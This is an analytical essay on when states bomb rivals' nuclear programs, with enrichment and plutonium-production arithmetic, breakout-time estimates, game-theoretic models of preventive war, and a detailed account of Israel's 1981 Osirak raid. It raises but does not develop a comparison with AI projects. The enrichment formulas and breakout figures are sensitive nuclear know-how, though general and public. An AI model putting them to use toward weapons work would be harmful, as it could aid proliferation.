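# The timing of preventive strikes on nuclear programs, and whether AI projects have comparable last-chance moments

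## How a nuclear program reaches a bomb, and what a strike can interrupt

A state that wants nuclear weapons normally needs years to make them, and a rival that learns of the effort may bomb it before it succeeds. Such an attack is called a counterproliferation strike. On 7 June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France in 1976. On 6 September 2007 it bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria had built with North Korean help and that, according to DW, was close to operating. Iran had been building enrichment plants since the early 2000s when Israel began a 12-day campaign against it on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, and both countries attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. Some strategists now ask whether a rival's AI project would offer a comparable last chance to strike. The answer depends on why these nuclear programs, after running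 for years, were attacked when they were.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, divides the work of acquiring a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft, missile or other carrier. The material is the hardest part to make and the easiest for outsiders to see. It has to be fissile, meaning its atoms split readily when they absorb a neutron and release enough new neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. Weapons use plutonium-239 or uranium-235.

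The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these planning figures allow for losses in manufacture, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Writers often mistake the IAEA's figures for the least a bomb needs.

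### The plutonium route

A state that chooses plutonium has to make it in a reactor. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists the plants needed, starting with a uranium mine and a mill, followed by plants for purification and fuel fabrication, and then the reactor. The list also includes a supply of heavy water or very pure graphite if the fuel is natural uranium. When the reactor runs, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons. Uranium-238 atoms, which are far more common, absorb some of these neutrons and turn into plutonium-239 over the following hours and days.

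The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time makes about 10 kg a year, a little more than one significant quantity. Operators who want weapon-grade plutonium take the fuel out early, because long irradiation builds up other plutonium isotopes that make a bomb harder to design.

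At this point the plutonium is still inside the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive by-products. Workers have to carry the fuel rods in heavy lead casks to a reprocessing plant, dissolve them in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium chemically, behind thick walls and lead shielding. According to a safeguards document on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, turning plutonium in irradiated fuel into bomb parts takes about one to three months. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot extract the plutonium.

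This route has one conspicuous date, the day operators load the reactor's fuel and start the chain reaction. This step is called fueling, or "going hot". Construction may take years and run behind schedule, but on that day the reactor starts making plutonium. Fresh fuel is only weakly radioactive, but once the reactor is running it also builds up fission products, which bombing could scatter over the surrounding country.

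### The uranium route

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer more than 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by a very small difference in mass. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, describes the usual method. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, which sends the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back.

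Two quantities describe the job. One is the feed, the uranium that goes in. For each kilogram of product the plant needs

F/P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

kilograms of feed, where xp, xf and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3% left in the waste, a kilogram at 5%, the level for an ordinary power reactor, takes 11.75 kg. A kilogram at 93% takes 232 kg.

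The other quantity is separative work, which measures the effort of sorting in separative work units, or SWU. The standard formula is

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. It gives 7.29 SWU for the kilogram at 5% and 202 SWU for the kilogram at 93%.

Most of the enrichment effort comes early. To make that one kilogram at 93%, a plant can first turn 232 kg of natural uranium into 19.7 kg at 5%. This step removes about 212 kg of unwanted material and, by Holdren's calculation, takes 71% of the separative work. By 60% enrichment, 97% of the work is done. Going from reactor fuel to bomb fuel therefore takes much less work than the difference in percentages suggests.

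Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the capacity of the state's centrifuges and on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock. On Holdren's figures, a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year, supplying a bomb that needs 25 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, would take about a year starting from natural uranium, three and a half months from a sufficient stock at 5%, and about ten days from a stock at 60%. These are ideal times, since operators would lose some days rearranging the cascades.

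Enrichment advances gradually, with no event comparable to a reactor's start-up. As the stock of enriched uranium grows and its enrichment level rises, the breakout time shrinks. The same centrifuges can serve power reactors or bombs. Holdren estimates that those supplying one large power reactor could do the enrichment for 15 to 30 simple bombs a year. Inspectors call uranium "highly enriched" from 20% upward, but that threshold is a convention on a continuous scale. Breakout estimates can also omit secret plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the one-year estimate behind the 2015 nuclear deal assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, so it left out whatever a secret plant might add.

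### Weaponization

Once a state has the material, it still has to build a bomb. Engineers convert the material to metal and machine the core, then add explosives, a neutron source, a reflector and firing electronics. In a gun-type bomb, which works with uranium, a propellant drives pieces of the metal together. In an implosion bomb, a shell of high explosive squeezes the core. This design takes less material but more skill, and its explosives must be tested. The Office of Technology Assessment judged, however, that a competent team could be confident that a simple fission weapon would work without a nuclear test.

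Engineers can also do much of this work before they have any bomb material, as Iraq did. Breakout time is therefore an unreliable measure of how soon a country could have a bomb, because a country that has enriched enough uranium may still need months to build the device if its engineers have hardly started. At the time of the 2015 deal with Iran, US intelligence estimated that Iran's remaining weaponization work would take about a year, and assumed that it could run alongside enrichment. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, spoke in 2023 of "several months" without explaining the figure, and Holdren reports respectable estimates from a month to a year.

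Weaponization is also the hardest stage to monitor. FDD, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Iran, notes in *Steps to Weaponization* that the plants that make nuclear material give off many signs, while weapon work can go on in small, nondescript buildings. FDD adds that Iran might move its weapons-grade uranium only about two months before finishing its devices.

### What bombs destroy and what survives

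| Step | How it advances | What a strike can destroy | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and starting a reactor | Slow construction, then a start-up date | The reactor | Designs, trained staff, fuel stored elsewhere |
| Making plutonium in the reactor | Grams a day | The reactor, with a risk of fallout | Spent fuel already moved out |
| Reprocessing | Plant opens on a date, then output accumulates | The shielded plant | Plutonium already separated and moved |
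| Enriching uranium | Continuous growth in stock, level and capacity | Centrifuge halls and the factories behind them | Cylinders of uranium, hidden plants, skill with the machines |
| Weaponization | Gradual and mostly out of sight | Known workshops and individual scientists | Design data, unknown workshops, other scientists |
| Nuclear test | A single date, and optional | Little that matters by then | Any other finished weapons |

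Airstrikes are best at destroying buildings and machines, so one raid can do more against a program that depends on fewer buildings. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main chokepoint, while Iran had many. A reactor is large and fixed, and a reprocessing plant is harder to hide and protect than an enrichment plant, according to Holdren.

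Nuclear material is a poorer target, as Iran after 2025 illustrates. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. But by November 2026 Tehran had still not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, according to Francois Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) puts the amount enriched to 60% at about 440 kg, most of it stored as gas in cylinders the size of scuba tanks. Much of it may be buried under rubble rather than destroyed.

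An attacker also cannot bomb a plant it does not know about. Some Iraqi sites survived the 1991 Gulf War untouched, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. In June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

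Knowledge is the most durable part of a program. The limits in the 2015 deal were meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later judged that returning to those limits would give less than a year, because Iranian engineers had learned from running better centrifuges. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024) predicted before the war that Iran's scientists could rebuild fairly quickly after a strike. By July 2026, satellite pictures in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* showed repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at the main sites, Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz. This is weak evidence of how quickly Iran could rebuild, since the war had resumed in February and engineers may have reasons to leave a watched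 site alone.

Attackers have tried to destroy a program's knowledge by killing the people who hold it. Jewish Virtual Library lists an estimated delay of one to two years from the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons project. Nobody can check that estimate, because it depends on how fast the program would have moved had he lived.

### Preventive strikes and four kinds of date

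A preemptive strike responds to an attack that is about to begin, while a preventive strike targets a danger expected later. Fuhrmann writes that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building nuclear weapons when Israel attacked, which makes both raids preventive. The Iranian case is more contested, because Israel cited weapons work while US intelligence publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. The distinction matters legally because the right of self-defense depends on how imminent an attack is, but writers often blur it. *The Fallout Factor in Targeting Iran's Nuclear Program*, by Doreen Horschig and Bailey Schiff for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "preemption" and "preventive" for the same raids.

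An army that preempts chooses when to attack based on the enemy's preparations. A state planning a preventive strike has no such preparations to respond to, so its timing must depend on something else, and there are four candidates.

Reactors have a fallout deadline, the date after which a strike would release so much radioactivity that the attacker would no longer order it. According to CSIS, a hit on Iran's running power plant at Bushehr could spread iodine-131 and cesium-137 through Iran and into the Gulf states, whereas Israel's strike on the unfinished reactor at Arak caused no contamination. At enrichment plants the danger is mainly chemical and stays largely inside the site, so fallout gives an attacker little reason to hurry a strike on a centrifuge program.

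A protection deadline falls when the target becomes too deep, too dispersed or too well defended to destroy. Israeli officials called that condition a zone of immunity. Tunneling and stronger air defenses bring the deadline closer even if the nuclear work makes no progress. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, for example, is about 300 feet underground.

A completion deadline is the date on which the rival has the weapon and can threaten to use it. This is the date most people have in mind, and it may be the hardest to observe, since a state can assemble a few bombs quietly and need not test one. Being close to a bomb does not protect a state as well as having one. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of nuclear latency (the capacity to build weapons), Iran's closeness to a bomb failed to deter Israel and the United States. A state may still consider a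 strike after its rival has an arsenal, as the Soviet Union seriously did in 1969, when it weighed attacking China's nuclear sites five years after China's first test.

The remaining candidate is a favorable window, a period when the attacker's own circumstances make a strike easier, however far the program has advanced. Fuhrmann gives an early example. In 1977 Israel approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. After Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iran had less to lose from a raid, and within days its jets bombed the Osirak reactor.

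Politicians often refer to a "point of no return", after which nobody can stop the program. They rarely say whether they mean the point when a strike would spread radioactive fallout, when the facilities are too well protected to destroy, or when the bomb is finished.

### The main attacks on nuclear sites

Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states without nuclear weapons, many of them during ordinary wars. The count predates the 2025 bombing of Iran, which L'Orient Today's *Nuclear sites in the Middle East targeted in the past* covers along with earlier raids in the region.

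- **1942–44, Norway:** British commandos fail to destroy the Norsk Hydro heavy-water plant in 1942; Allied bombers hit it in November 1943, and saboteurs sink a ferry carrying its heavy water in 1944.
- **September 1980, Iraq:** Iranian jets cause minor damage at Osirak.
- **7 June 1981, Iraq:** Israel destroys the Osirak reactor.
- **1984–87, Iran:** Iraq bombs the unfinished Bushehr power plant, on six or seven occasions by the count of David Rodman, a Times of Israel blogger.
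- **1991, Iraq:** The United States bombs the Tuwaitha research center and other sites during the Gulf War.
- **1991, Israel:** Iraq fires Scud missiles at the Dimona nuclear site and misses widely.
- **17 January 1993, Iraq:** US cruise missiles hit the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant.
- **December 1998, Iraq:** US and British forces strike a plant with machine tools for centrifuges during Operation Desert Fox.
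- **6 September 2007, Syria:** Israel destroys the al-Kibar reactor.
- **13 June 2025, Iran:** Israel opens its 12-day campaign against nuclear and military sites.
- **22 June 2025, Iran:** The United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.
- **From 28 February 2026, Iran:** A new US-Israeli war brings further strikes on nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.
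- **July 2026, Iran:** Tehran accuses the United States of hitting the unfinished Darkhovin power plant, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026).

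## Why an attacker waits, and what creates a deadline

States have usually let a rival's nuclear program run for years before attacking it, and they have left many programs alone. They could have attacked as soon as they learned of a program, often before there was much to bomb or any reactor was running.

### Reasons to wait

Bombing another country's nuclear sites can start a war, kill civilians and reduce foreign support for the attacker. A state that waits may never have to accept these consequences.

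One reason an attacker waits is that programs stall. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), report that from 2003 to early 2005 the United States and Israel appear to have estimated that Iran was within four years of a bomb. New developments in 2005 led Washington to push its estimate back to 2010 at the earliest. Iran had still not built a bomb when Israel attacked in 2025.

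A deal can also halt a program, at least for a time, as the 1994 Agreed Framework did with North Korea. In an early version of *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, Bas and Coe found that progress toward a bomb can win a state better terms for giving up its program. Some governments may therefore start programs as much for the prospect of a deal as for the weapon.

A state may also tolerate a rival with a bomb. Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. Israel never bombed Algeria's nuclear plants, and he thinks this was partly because the two countries had not fought a major war against each other.

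### The commitment problem

It is harder to explain why a state would strike at all than why it would wait. Both sides lose lives and resources by fighting, so some division of whatever they dispute, such as land or influence, should leave each better off than a war would.

Such a settlement would not last. A rival that accepts modest terms while it is weak can demand more once it has the bomb, because it would then do better in a war. It may promise not to, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. The stronger state foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

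Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied the problem for new weapons in general, from muskets among the Maori tribes of New Zealand to the first atomic bombs. They found that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. They also considered whether the state expecting to gain power could compensate the other side in advance, for instance by handing over territory. The shift would still be coming after the handover, so the other side would ask for more. A concession big enough to offset a nuclear weapon could also threaten the conceding state's survival.

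James Fearon argued in 1995 that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Bas and Coe found that fear of later wars also matters if new weapons can shift power in either direction.

All of this depends on what the stronger state expects, and its expectations can be wrong. It may attack a program that would have failed, or leave alone one that is about to succeed. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. But he did nothing to stop the Soviet program, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Bas and Coe attribute American restraint partly to a belief that the Soviets would need much longer.

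The commitment problem gives a state a reason to strike from the first day of a program until the bomb is finished, so it does not explain why the state strikes in one year rather than another.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what determines when an attacker strikes. Suppose that a strike would do the attacker harm K = 20 and a rival bomb would do it harm L = 100, on one scale that combines lives, money and diplomatic damage. Each year, the rival finishes the bomb with probability p, and the program ends without a strike with probability s = 0.10, through technical failure, a deal or a change of government. The calculation assumes that a strike ends the program for good.

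If the attacker waits a year, and strikes then if it still needs to, its expected cost is

pL + (1 − p − s)K.

It pays L if the rival finishes first, nothing if the program ends, and K otherwise. Striking now costs K, so waiting is cheaper when

p(L − K) < sK.

The left side is the extra loss the attacker risks by waiting, and the right side is the loss it can expect to avoid if the program ends without a strike. With these numbers the condition is 80p < 2, or p < 0.025, so the attacker should wait as long as it thinks the rival has less than a 1 in 40 chance of finishing within the year.

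| Situation | Cost of striking now | Expected cost of waiting a year | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, strike costs the same next year | 20 | 18 | Wait |
| p = 0.01, strike costs the same next year | 20 | 18.8 | Wait |
| p = 0.05, strike costs the same next year | 20 | 22 | Strike |
| p = 0, strike costs 40 next year | 20 | 36 | Strike |

If the attacker's loss from a rival bomb were 200, the threshold would fall to about 0.011, and the attacker would act on a much smaller danger. If the loss from a strike were always 40, perhaps because the attacker expected to have to repeat it, the threshold would rise to about 0.067.

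If these numbers never change, the attacker either strikes on the first day or waits until the program ends or produces a bomb. A strike after years of waiting therefore means that either one of the numbers or the attacker's beliefs about them changed.

Increases in p and K affect the date of the strike differently. If p is zero this year but will be high next year because the rival is about to open a reprocessing plant, the attacker can still wait. It can strike at the start of next year, before the danger begins, with K unchanged. If it can watch the program clearly, it will tend to strike late.

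An attacker may strike much earlier if the strike will cost more later. In the last row of the table, the rival has no chance of finishing the bomb this year. But the cost of a strike will rise from 20 now to 40 next year, and there is a 90% chance that the program will still be running, so waiting has an expected cost of 36. Even a rise to a little over 22 would make the attacker strike now.

The figure of 36 assumes that the attacker would still strike after the loss from striking rises to 40, but it might not. Suppose the yearly chance of completion were 0.05 from next year on. One program in three would then end in a bomb, so never striking would mean an average loss of about 33. Because that is less than 40, the attacker would not strike later. Waiting this year would then mean an average loss of 30, still more than the 20 from striking now. Fallout deadlines and protection deadlines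 work this way. The attacker would let the program run after the date passes, so it has to strike beforehand, even if the bomb is years away.

The same arithmetic applies to a favorable window. A strike's drawbacks for the attacker may total 20 units today and 40 next year because a reactor will be running by then, or because the attacker will have lost an ally or a safe route for its aircraft. We cannot tell from the date of a strike alone which of these drove the decision.

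### When the attacker cannot see the program clearly

In practice an attacker does not know p. Bas and Coe built their 2016 model around this uncertainty. Over a series of periods, the United States bargains over disputed issues with a state that wants the bomb, which they call the proliferant. The proliferant must complete two stages of work, in order, to get the bomb. Each attempt at the first stage succeeds with probability ε, and each attempt at the second succeeds with probability λ. At the start of each period after the first, US intelligence learns the program's true stage with probability σ and otherwise learns nothing. The United States then either goes to war or makes an offer.

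Bas and Coe solve the game from the end backward. Once the proliferant has the bomb, the United States concedes more and there is no war. One step earlier, when the United States knows that the program has reached the second stage and there is no nonproliferation deal, the early version of the paper gives the condition for war as

w − a + m(w − v) > 1 + m(a + b), with m = δλ / (1 − δ).

Here w is the US chance of winning a war before the proliferant has the bomb, and v is the chance afterwards. The costs of war in each period are a for the United States and b for the proliferant, as shares of the whole stake, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. The condition can be rewritten as

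m(w − v − a − b) > 1 − w + a.

The loss of power, w − v, has to exceed the combined costs of war by enough to make up for what the United States gives up by fighting now instead of taking the best peaceful terms available. In one of Bas and Coe's illustrations, with w = 0.9, v = 0.55, a = 0.05, b = 0.01 and δ = 0.8, the United States attacks a known second-stage program if its chance of success in each period is above about 13%. This threshold corresponds to the 0.025 in the simpler example. If the condition fails, the United States tolerates the program at the first stage too, and the proliferant eventually gets its bomb.

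If the condition holds, the United States still does not attack at the first stage unless the chance of a sudden jump to the bomb is very high. It waits until it receives intelligence that the program has reached the second stage, or until a certain number of periods have passed without any report. Its suspicion grows during the silence. When ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, Bas and Coe's formula puts the probability that the program has reached the second stage at 77% after five silent periods and 94% after ten. When λ = 0.5, the probability never passes 43%, because the second stage is easy and a program that had reached it would probably have produced a bomb already.

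By accepting a longer silence, the United States delays the losses of war and leaves time for reassuring news, but it also gives the program more chances to succeed. It will wait less time if it expects a larger shift in power, and longer if war would bring greater losses.

Chance therefore decides much of what happens. The early version of the paper describes four courses that events can take, with a historical case for each:

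- The program succeeds sooner than anyone expected, as the Soviet one did in 1949.
- Intelligence reports that the program has advanced, and the attack follows at once. Bas and Coe place Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria here.
- Suspicion grows without firm evidence until it leads to war. They suggest, with a "perhaps", that fear of Israel's program played this part for Egypt in 1967.
- Suspicion grows into a crisis, and then news arrives that the program is still at an early stage. They cite Iraq in the 1990s.

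The third course can lead to what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war, in which the attacker finds out afterwards that the program was still stuck in the first stage. The attacker correctly believed that its rival wanted a bomb but overestimated how close the rival was to getting one. Attacking was still a reasonable choice given what it knew.

Some policies can also backfire in this model. Sabotage slows a program, but the United States feels safe waiting longer, and the extra time can give the program more chances than the sabotage took away. Better intelligence makes mistaken wars less likely, but it also brings more reports that the program is still at an early stage, and each report gives the program more time.

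The model has two limits that matter for predicting when a state will strike. Bas and Coe treat the costs of war as fairly stable over time, so the date depends only on the program's progress and what the attacker learns about it. Nothing in the model resembles a reactor that will soon be too dangerous to bomb. War in the model also settles the dispute for good, whereas Israel's strikes in 1981 and 2007 each destroyed one building. In *Arms Diffusion and War* they defend this simplification by arguing that a limited raid would happen for the same reasons as a full war, and that the choice between the two would depend only on which was more cost-effective. This is a plausible account of why states attack. But a single raid may only delay a program, so the attacker also has to consider how long the delay would be at each possible date, and the model does not cover that.

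### Striking on ambiguous evidence

In Bas and Coe's model, without a deal, the proliferant always wants the bomb and the attacker knows it. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines the case where the attacker is unsure whether its rival has a weapons program.

They argue that if everyone could see a decision to build weapons, the threat of preventive war would deter it, and there would be peace. But a state may hope to build weapons in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective preventive war is, the more often it will hit states that were not building weapons, because a state that expects such a war to work has good reason not to start a program, so more of the suspects will be innocent.

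Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had been under suspicion for years, but they argue that the invasion came when it did because the attacks of 11 September 2001 led American officials to expect worse consequences from an Iraqi bomb. In the worked example, this is a rise in L, which lowers the threshold for striking even if Iraq makes no progress. The invaders found no active nuclear program.

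A mistake is worse in Debs and Monteiro's model than in Bas and Coe's, because the attacker has gone to war over a program that does not exist. Bas and Coe trace preventive war to the rival's inability to make a binding promise, while Debs and Monteiro give more weight to poor information. They argue that a rival would usually not start a program the attacker could see.

### What the record of strikes can show

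*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and tested what made such cases more likely. Serious consideration included leaders approving an attack that never took place, asking another government to help with one, or arguing for one in private deliberations.

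Attacks were more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, the state with the program was highly autocratic, or the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation did not appear to influence them. Fuhrmann gives both concerns more weight in his later chapter. He writes that fear of condemnation was one reason India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

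These factors help explain which programs are in danger, but they are much less useful for explaining when strikes happen, because they change slowly. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973, before Iraq bought its reactor, and Iraq was a dictatorship throughout the program. The rivalry was about as bitter in 1979 as in 1981.

The three factors do not include how close the target is to a bomb. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe argue that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most of these confrontations unfolded and ended, a result they describe as contrary to previous studies. But earlier research was not unanimous. In *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012), Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to the bomb, though they studied military conflict in general rather than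 strikes on nuclear sites.

Bas and Coe relied on intelligence estimates from the time, counting a program as "nearing success" if the earliest likely date for a bomb was four years away or less. They divided national programs into episodes, starting a new one whenever an interruption sent a program back to its first stage, as in Iraq after the 1981 raid and again after the 1991 Gulf War. One of their tests covers 22 such episodes.

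Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) reports that, in peacetime, states attacked in about 6% of the cases where a program seemed to be nearing success and in 1.9% of the others. They were more than 14 times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near. These percentages must refer to units smaller than the 22 episodes, most likely single years in which a state was watching a program, because one attack in 22 episodes would already be 4.5%.

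Governments have considered strikes more often than they have carried them out, so the finding about serious consideration is stronger than the finding about actual attacks, which rests on very few events. If the 219 cases that Chicago Policy Review mentions are the whole sample, the two rates imply between four and thirteen attacks, so moving one or two from one group to the other could change the comparison a good deal.

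Some classifications are open to dispute. Bas and Coe had estimates only from the United States, so they used these as a proxy for other potential attackers' beliefs. They assumed that the United States, Israel or both seriously considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, years for which few documents are public, though they report that the results hold without such assumptions. They excluded the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they regard as punishment rather than prevention.

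Bas and Coe assume that nobody thought Iraq's or Syria's program was nearing success when Israel bombed it, because neither country had finished its reactor. The two best-known peacetime raids therefore fall in the 1.9%, among attacks on programs that still had years to go. This fits poorly with a theory in which the attacker waits until a bomb seems imminent. In the early version of the paper, the same two raids are instead examples of attacks on a program that has just reached its second stage.

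Both raids better fit the last row of the worked example, where the bomb is distant but the downsides of a strike are about to grow. Two raids by one country are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the statistics cannot settle the question. Estimates of the years left until a bomb don't measure how large those downsides would have been that year or the next. The lists also leave out governments that never started a program because they expected an attack.

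## Reactor fueling as a deadline at Osirak in 1981

Israel said it bombed Osirak between four weeks and three months before the reactor was due to start. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet defended the timing in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), issued within two days of the raid.

The Israeli cabinet argued that the raid had to come before Iraq put the reactor into operation, which it said reliable sources expected at the beginning of July or the beginning of September 1981. Bombing the reactor after that, it said, would cause "massive radioactive lethal fallout over the city of Baghdad" and hurt tens of thousands of residents. The cabinet concluded that once the reactor was hot, "no government of Israel could contemplate bombing the reactor", and Israel would have to look on while Iraq made atomic bombs.

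This is a fallout deadline of the kind in the worked example. But the argument also assumes that after the start-up only bombing the reactor could stop Iraq, and the cabinet did not defend that assumption. The State Department questioned a related point in comments that the U.S. Senate printed in the record of its June 1981 hearings on the raid. A reactor run to make as much plutonium as possible would use several cores of fresh fuel a year, so France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped the work by withholding it. Begin did not trust France to do that.

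### Appeals and postponements

Two days after the raid, Samuel Lewis (1981), the US ambassador to Israel, reminded Washington in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* that Begin had pressed the Carter administration about Iraq throughout the second half of 1980. The new Reagan administration seemed not to know this. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* confirms through archival research that the raid surprised Reagan's officials.

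On 17 July 1980 Begin spent a whole meeting with Lewis on his fear that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons. He asked President Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis's summary does not mention fallout. The reactor's fuel was 93% enriched, so Iraq might have tried to make a bomb from it directly, without starting the reactor. Lewis warned Washington that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly with an air strike.

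Begin had to wait until 22 August for Carter's answer, and it did not reassure him. He told Lewis that Israel "does not intend to rely on promises".

Iraq invaded Iran that September. On 29 September the embassy reported hints that Israel might use the war as cover for an air strike on Iraq's nuclear sites, and the next day two Iranian F-4 jets attacked Osirak. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the head of Israeli army intelligence had urged Iran to bomb the reactor. The jets did little damage, but they scared away the French and Italian technicians for several months. Lewis came to believe that Israel had planned its own raid, dropped it when Iran attacked first, and revived it when the technicians returned and the reactor again seemed likely to start.

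*Attack*, Time's reconstruction of the raid, dates the decision slightly later. In its account, Begin's ministerial defense committee discussed a strike in September, partly because an intelligence report had warned that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and two other ministers objected that a raid would damage relations with the United States. Begin prevailed in October, with support from Ariel Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir. Israel then set five dates for the raid.

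| Planned date | What happened, according to Time |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Israel called off the raid because most French technicians had left |
| February 1981 | Israel called it off after Yadin repeated his objections |
| March 1981 | Israel called it off for reasons it did not disclose |
| May 1981 | Begin postponed it after the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, objected to the timing |
| 7 June 1981 | Israel carried out the raid |

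The November cancellation is the best evidence that Israel timed the raid by the reactor's expected start-up. With the technicians gone, a raid would have killed fewer foreigners, and the war still offered cover, so a government looking only for a convenient moment would have gone ahead. Begin's government waited because it assumed that work on the reactor had stopped indefinitely.

The technicians' departure also delayed any Iraqi bomb, so the cancellation would make sense for a government worried only about when Iraq would complete one. But Lewis understood Begin to fear a weapons capability within one, two or three years, so a government concerned only with the bomb could have let the reactor run for some months before attacking.

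Israeli politics caused the postponements of February and May. Israel could accept the delays as long as the start-up still seemed some way off, and they had one military benefit. The original plan relied on older F-4 jets, but Israel had since received its first F-16s from the United States. Time reported that tests showed the F-16s could just make the 1,300-mile round trip without refueling in the air, and that selected pilots practiced on a full-scale model in the Sinai desert.

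Around 22 May, Begin's office received two intelligence reports that Iraq might start the reactor as early as the first week of July. On 22 May an opposition politician, Moshe Shahal, learned of the plan from Ezer Weizman, a former defense minister who thought it reckless. The leak may also have hurried Begin, since Iraq could have strengthened its air defenses if it had heard of the plan. On 5 June he ordered the raid for two days later.

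### The election, Syria and the choice of day

Israelis were due to vote on 30 June, and Lewis wrote that electoral considerations "were not totally absent". A successful raid might win Begin votes. He also had reason to act before the election because he might lose to Peres, who had objected to the timing, and could then no longer order the raid. Neither motive explains why Israel had first scheduled the raid for November 1980, more than seven months before the vote.

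The election may still have affected how Begin handled the uncertain start date. A start in the first week of July would have left only days for a raid after the vote, while a September start would have given a new government two months to prepare and gather better intelligence. Begin acted on the earlier date, which was the cautious choice given his fear of fallout and also suited a prime minister who might soon be out of office. The record does not show how much each consideration influenced him.

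Syria had moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon that spring, and the United States was trying to get them out by diplomacy. Two days after the raid, Lewis, the ambassador, also suspected that Begin had meant it to show Syria what could follow if it refused to remove them. Israel had already set and dropped three dates for the raid before the missile crisis began, so the crisis could at most have influenced which week Israel chose.

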